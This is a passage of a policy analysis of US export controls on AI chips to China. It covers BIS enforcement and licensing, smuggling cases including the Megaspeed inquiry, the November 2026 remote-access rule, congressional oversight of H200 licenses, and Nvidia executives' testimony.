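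The administration says its slower pace reflects better screening. A White House spokesman said the days of "rubberstamping" were over, and Kessler also complained that the previous administration had rubberstamped applications. BIS approved 85% of applications in fiscal 2023, but a high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since companies may avoid applying for sales they expect BIS to refuse.

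BIS's record on the Entity List also makes the administration's claim less convincing. Warren wrote that the agency had added no organizations to the list between October 9, 2025 and late July 2026, compared with 465 entries in 2023. Trade negotiations may explain some of that gap, but they would not make the screening stricter.

### Kessler's defense and what penalties measure

Kessler defended his record by telling Meeks's committee in July 2026 that BIS had imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. He said administrative penalties in 2026 were already double the previous year's. His examples from the past year were a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, a $95 million penalty on Cadence over chip-design software, and $36 million in penalties on Bosch over micro-electronics and automotive software.

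These penalties may deter other companies, particularly those that had treated fines as a business cost, but they do not measure how much diversion BIS prevented. The total depends heavily on a few large cases, and the Applied Materials settlement alone equals more than three-quarters of the 2025 figure. Penalties also come long after the conduct they punish, so a high total may reflect violations and investigative work from several years earlier. Kharon, which sells risk data, described the early 2026 penalties as the result of long-running investigations, almost all concerning sales to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

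BIS can also collect large sums more easily from an established company than from a smuggler with few assets in the United States. None of Kessler's three examples involved finished AI chips. A better measure would be the share of exported AI chips that inspectors find with the approved buyer, or how quickly BIS stops shipments after a credible tip.

Kessler himself said that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. In June 2025, according to Axios, he had asked for money for nearly 200 enforcement agents in the United States and an increase in overseas export control officers from 12 to 30. In July 2026 he asked for much more:

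| Enforcement | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Kessler and Meeks largely agree on this point. In their 2025 letter, Meeks and Lofgren offered to help BIS get the tools and resources it needed. But Kessler requested only 38 more positions for Export Administration, which would leave licensing far behind enforcement. New agents also need training and security clearances before they can work on complex cases, so even a fully funded request would take time to have much effect.

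### Smuggling cases

The evidence of AI chip smuggling includes guilty pleas, charges not yet tested in court, and an investigation in which prosecutors had announced no charges by mid-November 2026.

| Who | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu | Pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Two businessmen in the same investigation | In custody in December 2025, accused of export and smuggling offenses |
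| Three people accused over AI servers | Indicted by July 2026 |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | Under criminal investigation in November 2026 |

MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) reported that Hsu and his company exported or tried to export at least $160 million in Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That figure includes attempted exports, so it does not show how many chips reached China. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

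The Justice Department announced the case on December 8, 2025, the same day Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Nextgov reported that Meeks raised the case at the January 2026 hearing. He said Trump's promise to refuse licenses to bad actors did not remove the risk of smuggling, and he doubted that the administration would choose the right customers. Supporters of the sales could argue that legal access reduces demand for smuggled H200s, but it would not reduce demand for Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, which remained off limits.

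The later indictment concerns a much larger operation. Kessler said BIS agents had helped obtain charges against three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers containing advanced chips through Southeast Asia. He presented the case as a success, and it shows that investigators can uncover a large network. But if prosecutors prove the charges, the scheme involved billions of dollars' worth of equipment before anyone was charged.

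### The Megaspeed inquiry

The Megaspeed case has drawn more attention to BIS itself than any other. The Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed the investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement on November 16, 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), Commerce had opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and federal agents inspected the company in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, then one of its executives. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry.

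The statement followed press reports of a relationship between her and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. American authorities reportedly suspected her of spying for China. Treasury Secretary Bessent accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China. His accusation is harder to dismiss as partisan because it came from inside the cabinet, though he also had an interest in blaming Lutnick's department.

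On November 17 Meeks, Kamlager-Dove and Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment firm that Lutnick ran until he joined the government and that his family still controls. The firm reportedly held more than $1.3 billion in Nvidia stock when he took office. Citing media reports that Lutnick had kept Megaspeed off the Entity List, the lawmakers asked whether he had compromised national security to make money for his adult children and the firm (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They acknowledged that this depended on the reports being accurate. They also noted that the firm had sold about half its Nvidia stock while officials were examining Alice Huang's links to Jensen Huang, so the investment alone does not establish a motive.

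House Democrats wrote to Lutnick two days later about Nvidia's influence on the investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026) named Meeks and Kamlager-Dove as the senders and reported a December 1 deadline. The lawmakers asked whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry or transferred it to the Justice Department. The departments' joint statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

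The public timeline is consistent with political interference, but also with an overloaded agency handing a complex criminal case to prosecutors. The delay in putting Megaspeed on the Entity List is harder to explain. A listing would have restricted sales by every supplier, not just Nvidia. Investigators sometimes hold off to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of their interest since the June 2025 inspection.

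Republicans are asking questions too. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, requested briefings from Nvidia and Commerce on November 18 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*). Senator Tom Cotton said something had gone "badly wrong" inside Commerce (Mollman 2026, *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*). Senators from both parties wanted to know why the department had taken so long to blacklist the company, and Lutnick was due to face the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. The White House said Trump had complete confidence in him.

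### The November 2026 rule

BIS already required a license to send advanced AI chips to companies based in China, including their operations in other countries. A Chinese company could still rent computing power from someone else's data center abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts that practice. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the main changes:

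- **Remote access:** Exporters need a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau, China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that start providing such access later also need one.
- **Countries with a diversion risk:** Advanced chips need a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies operating there are exempt if the required reports are filed.
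- **Chip manufacturing:** Chip designers in certain countries have fewer ways to show that their advanced chips fall outside the controls.

The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 chip scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, whether in one data center or spread across linked ones. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online retailers.

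The rule will be difficult to enforce because an inspector can count the chips in a building, but finding out who is using them remotely requires customer records and knowing each customer's ultimate parent company. The rule makes data centers and exporters investigate their customers, which spreads the work but leaves BIS dependent on what they find and report. Singapore's police accompanied BIS agents to Megaspeed in 2025, and BIS will need similar help to check data centers in other countries.

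The first deadline will also test the licensing staff. Data centers that already provide this level of access must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027. BIS normally has 90 days to decide an application, so even an operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline if BIS took all 90. If BIS took 62 days, its average in 2025, an operator would have about four weeks to prepare its application. BIS will also be receiving new applications for chip sales to the five countries.

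BIS plans to pressure governments as well as companies. It may impose import restrictions or tougher licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. This resembles the approach Kessler described in March 2025, and it carries the risk Meeks and Lofgren warned about, because BIS would be threatening the governments whose help it needs.

Responsibility within the administration is also unclear. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which BIS must now interpret and enforce. The day after the rule took effect, Trump said "we're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", although the rule allows them under license. He added that he had not briefed his officials,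 which left companies unsure whether to prepare for a licensing system or a ban.

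## The dispute over what Congress is told about chip licenses

BIS's license files could show who is buying American chips in China, on what terms, and whether any department objected. Most of this material is not public, but ECRA gives some members of Congress access to it. Meeks used that right in December 2025 to demand information on the H200 sales. By Meeks's account, Commerce delivered some of it nearly two months late, and he could not then publish it or stop the license.

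### The right to see license files

Section 4820 of the U.S. Code requires Commerce to keep confidential what companies submit to obtain a license, unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. An exception gives committee chairs and ranking members access to information obtained under the export regulations, and they can request it without a committee vote or the other party's agreement. Elizabeth Warren has the same right as Meeks because she is the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee.

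The clause sets no deadline and no penalty for delay. It is also unclear how much it covers beyond what companies submit. Meeks and Warren read it as covering license approvals, conditions and the evidence behind a decision (Office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). The statute lists only reports and license applications as examples, and Commerce could argue that it did not "obtain" a memo that its own staff wrote. But Congress added that nothing in the section authorizes withholding information from Congress.

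Members who receive confidential information this way may not disclose it unless the full committee decides that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest". A ranking member can therefore read a file and question officials about it in private, but needs votes from the majority party to publish it.

### The demand of December 22, 2025

Two weeks after Trump announced the H200 sales, Meeks and Warren wrote to Kessler asking for information on the decision by January 12, 2026, and a briefing for their committees before BIS approved any H200 license. They argued that the sales would conflict with ECRA's aim of restricting exports that add significantly to another country's military potential, noting that the Justice Department had just called such chips "integral to modern military applications". They also objected that BIS had approved tens of thousands of advanced chips for the United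 Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in November, despite both countries' close relationships with China.

On the day of the deadline, Meeks and Gabe Amo, the committee's vice ranking member, wrote to Lutnick that the 25% charge was probably illegal and gave the government a reason to approve more chips than was good for national security (*Office of Congressman Gabe Amo's Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips (2026)*). BIS announced its H200 rule the next day.

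Nvidia disclosed on February 25 that the administration had approved sales. Meeks and Warren then said that they had "finally received information" about the first license approval, nearly two months late, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. The deadline was January 12, which puts the information's arrival in late February or early March. BIS had not yet announced its rule on that date and perhaps had no approved license to hand over. That may explain part of the delay, but it would not explain withholding any applications BIS already had.

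Meeks and Warren said the information had left them "more concerned than ever", but they could not reveal the details. Republicans controlled both committees, so publishing the file required Republican votes. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the file justified the lawmakers' concern. Meeks and Warren also could not use the file to stop the sale, because the clause does not suspend a license while members read the file or allow a committee to reject one. They did not mention whether Kessler had given the briefing, which would have been their best chance to object in time.

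### The case for the H200 rule

The rule set several conditions for a license, according to Nextgov:

- The exporter must show that the sale will not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures, including customer screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip's performance and security.

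At the January hearing, Mast also said that BIS would approve no chips for a military end user and that the rule included "very specific controls" against remote access by a number of end users. The condition on production capacity also addresses the former officials' warning that sales to China would leave fewer chips for Americans.

Some Republicans argued that the sales would help control China's AI ambitions by making the country reliant on a second-tier American chip. Licensing also lets BIS learn the buyer's name and set conditions, which it can't do when chips are smuggled. Mast defended the rule's safeguards against Democratic criticism, but he also said he would advise Trump not to sell H200s to China.

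The main objection was that BIS could not enforce the ban on military use. Representative Jim Costa, a Democrat, said the ban "rings hollow" because Beijing deliberately breaks down barriers between civilian and military development. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the requirement would be very difficult or impossible to enforce. Bill Huizenga, a Republican who welcomed the rule, said it would be only as good as the government's willingness to enforce it.

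### How much BIS has licensed

Legis1 reported that BIS had approved roughly $10 billion in licenses tied to the H200 by July 2026. Kessler told Meeks's committee on July 14 that exporters had shipped only a very small quantity of chips under those licenses. The license total is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power China has gained.

Beijing may have done more than BIS to hold down sales. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs authorities had told agents not to bring in Nvidia's chips, and that officials had told technology companies to buy them only when absolutely necessary. If Beijing relaxes its position, companies could use the existing approvals to ship many more chips.

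The total also helps test Meeks and Amo's warning about incentives. A 25% charge on $10 billion of sales would raise $2.5 billion, very little compared with annual federal spending of about $7 trillion. The money alone gives officials a weak reason to approve risky sales, though they might value the payments as a political success.

At the same hearing, Huizenga questioned Kessler about guidance that BIS issued on May 31. The guidance appeared to let Chinese companies keep Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips even if they had obtained them through smuggling or loopholes.

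### Bills that would bind BIS

A ban on AI chip sales to China would not depend on how quickly Commerce answers letters. *House Democrats Introduce Bill to Ban US AI Chip Sales to China* (Roy, 2025) reports that Meeks led 13 House Democrats in introducing his proposed ban on December 18, 2025. Under such a law, BIS could not approve a sale, and the president could not offer one in trade talks. But Congress might be slow to revise the ban as Chinese chips improve.

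Roll Call reported that Mast's bill sets two thresholds for chip power. The bill would require a license for chips above the lower threshold and prohibit exports of chips above the higher one to countries of concern. Meeks said the bill would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years. The H200 would remain available under license, subject to congressional review.

Congress would need a joint resolution to block a license, and the president can veto it, so opponents of a sale he supports would probably need two-thirds of both chambers. Mast compared the system to the one for foreign arms sales, where vetoes have been a serious obstacle. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

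Review could still delay a sale and give opponents time to organize, which Meeks considered an advantage. Darrell Issa, who voted present, said "Congress is not a good regulator." He worried about delays to chip production and suggested moving the review to the start of the application process.

The committee's 42–2 vote for Mast's bill in January also suggests more agreement between the parties about the H200 than there was. The committee rejected, along party lines, an amendment from Amo that would have declared that selling the chip to China endangers national security, but would not have stopped any sales.

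Neither bill appears to have become law. On December 4, 2026, Mast and John Moolenaar were still urging Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Both bills, like the Meeks–Issa bill, will lapse in January if Congress has not passed them.

### The letter to Trump

On November 24, 2026, Meeks and the senior Democrats on the Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, and Oversight committees also wrote to Trump about reports that a suspected Chinese agent might have compromised Jensen Huang, and asked what the White House knew about the possible security risk at Nvidia. Huang had resigned as chief executive on November 12, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23 after Trump intervened.

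The letter asked when Trump had learned of the concern, who had told him, what he had done to limit the risk, and whether the government was investigating. It also requested all communications between Nvidia's board and the White House or senior officials from the resignation to the reinstatement (*House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' House Democrats Demand Answers from Trump on NVIDIA (2026)*). Trump had first denied hearing about the risks in May, then said they "could have been mentioned".

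ECRA's information clause is of little help to Meeks here, because most of these records would be unrelated to a license or an export investigation.

### What Nvidia said about diversion and vetting

Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath on December 1 and 2 before the chairs and ranking members of the Foreign Affairs and China select committees. Huang answered questions for nearly 12 hours. He said "I do not recall" 138 times, by the Republicans' count.

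In 2025, when not under oath, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In his transcribed interview, he testified that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, according to *House Foreign Affairs Committee's Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview (2026)*. Meeks went slightly further and said Huang had admitted that some Nvidia chips had reached China through diversion (*House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang (2026)*). Both parties treated the testimony as a retreat, though Huang refused to say whether he stood by his earlier remark and pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures.

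Teter gave a less reassuring description of those procedures. He said no single executive was responsible for export controls, whereas Huang had described Teter as the main person in charge. Nvidia did not know where all its controlled chips were and often could not identify cloud providers' customers. It did not tell the government when it blocked sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026).

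Mast said Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang. Nvidia replied that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's and reflects the company's commitment to working with the government on national security (*ChinaTechNews.com's Nvidia Lawyer ‘Absolutely’ Contradicted Jensen Huang (2026)*).

Teter's account of the H200 licenses matters more for the rule Mast had defended. In early 2026 Kessler sent Teter draft security conditions, and Teter shared them with Chinese customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance. The customers proposed edits, which Teter combined into the position he presented on the interagency call. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee described this as Chinese military companies helping write American security conditions.

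The buyers had an obvious interest in weaker terms, though a defender could argue that BIS needs to know whether buyers can comply before it settles the terms, and that applicants often negotiate conditions. The Republicans did not say in their summary which edits BIS accepted, which is the important question. The license files might show this if they include successive drafts.

Teter testified that he was not aware of any Nvidia inspections inside China after delivery to confirm that authorized customers were using the H200s. He said Nvidia's new tracking system, which covered more than 100,000 chips, was poorly suited to the H200, an older-generation chip. His testimony was about Nvidia's own checks, so it does not rule out inspections by BIS.

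The Republicans also reported that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to sell H200s through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix. When asked about reports that these firms might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Preventing it matters under the rule because BIS cannot keep H200s from Chinese military users if approved buyers can pass them on inside the country.

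### Contacts with the administration

Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his main contacts in the administration. He generally spoke to Trump one-on-one by phone. He routinely deleted text messages but could not recall whether he had deleted any to or from Trump or Lutnick, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*. Meeks said Huang had promised to preserve such messages in future. Federal law generally requires officials to keep messages about government business, so the government may still have copies of the earlier ones.

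Meeks asked whether anyone connected to Beijing had influenced Huang's lobbying. Huang acknowledged direct contact with senior Chinese officials but denied that they had asked him to oppose export controls or to seek approval for H200 or Blackwell sales. He also denied that Alice Huang had made such requests.

Teter testified that in 2025 he asked BIS enforcement officials about the Megaspeed investigation, after Kessler directed him to them. His testimony answers one of House Democrats' November questions by confirming that Nvidia contacted investigators. The officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing case, so his account does not show that his inquiry succeeded.

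The transcript of Teter's interview, released on December 7, also supports what Meeks had said about the 15% charge on H20 sales. Teter said he had told the administration that Nvidia would not pay because no statute or regulation authorized the charge, and that the company had paid nothing on the few chips it shipped. In *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, Gooding quoted Teter's view that both ECRA and the Constitution barred the charge.

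Huang said he had personally bargained over the H200 charge. According to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026), Trump first asked for 50%, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%. This account is hard to reconcile with Huang's insistence that the charge was a regulation and not an agreement.

Both witnesses said the White House had been in touch before they testified. Huang received guidance that included a reminder to be "thoughtful", which Meeks called a veiled attempt to limit Huang's testimony. Teter's lawyers received an instruction about executive privilege, the president's power to keep some communications confidential. Teter said he had not read the instruction and that it had not restricted his answers.

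A Justice Department official told Newsweek on November 30 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in smuggling investigations. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the company was cooperating and was "not a target", according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Nvidia said it cooperated with all government requests for information.

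Meeks questioned how thoroughly the government had examined Huang's conduct. Trump had said an investigation cleared Huang before his reinstatement, but Meeks said Huang testified that no one from the administration had contacted him or Nvidia's staff.

### Meeks's plans as chair

Meeks called the Huang interview "just the start" of overdue oversight. He said he still wanted to examine Nvidia's compliance procedures and its communications with the administration. He also wanted to know why officials had not told Nvidia about their security concerns, carefully vetted and rejected H200 applications, or adopted new rules against smuggling. BIS's November rule does restrict some routes for diversion, but it came about two years after Commerce opened the Megaspeed inquiry.

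As chair, Meeks will have the same right to see license files that he has as ranking member. The main change is that Democrats will have the votes to publish confidential license information if they decide that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest. Meeks will also be able to subpoena records that his right to see license files may not cover, such as BIS's internal analysis, although the administration could resist by claiming executive privilege.
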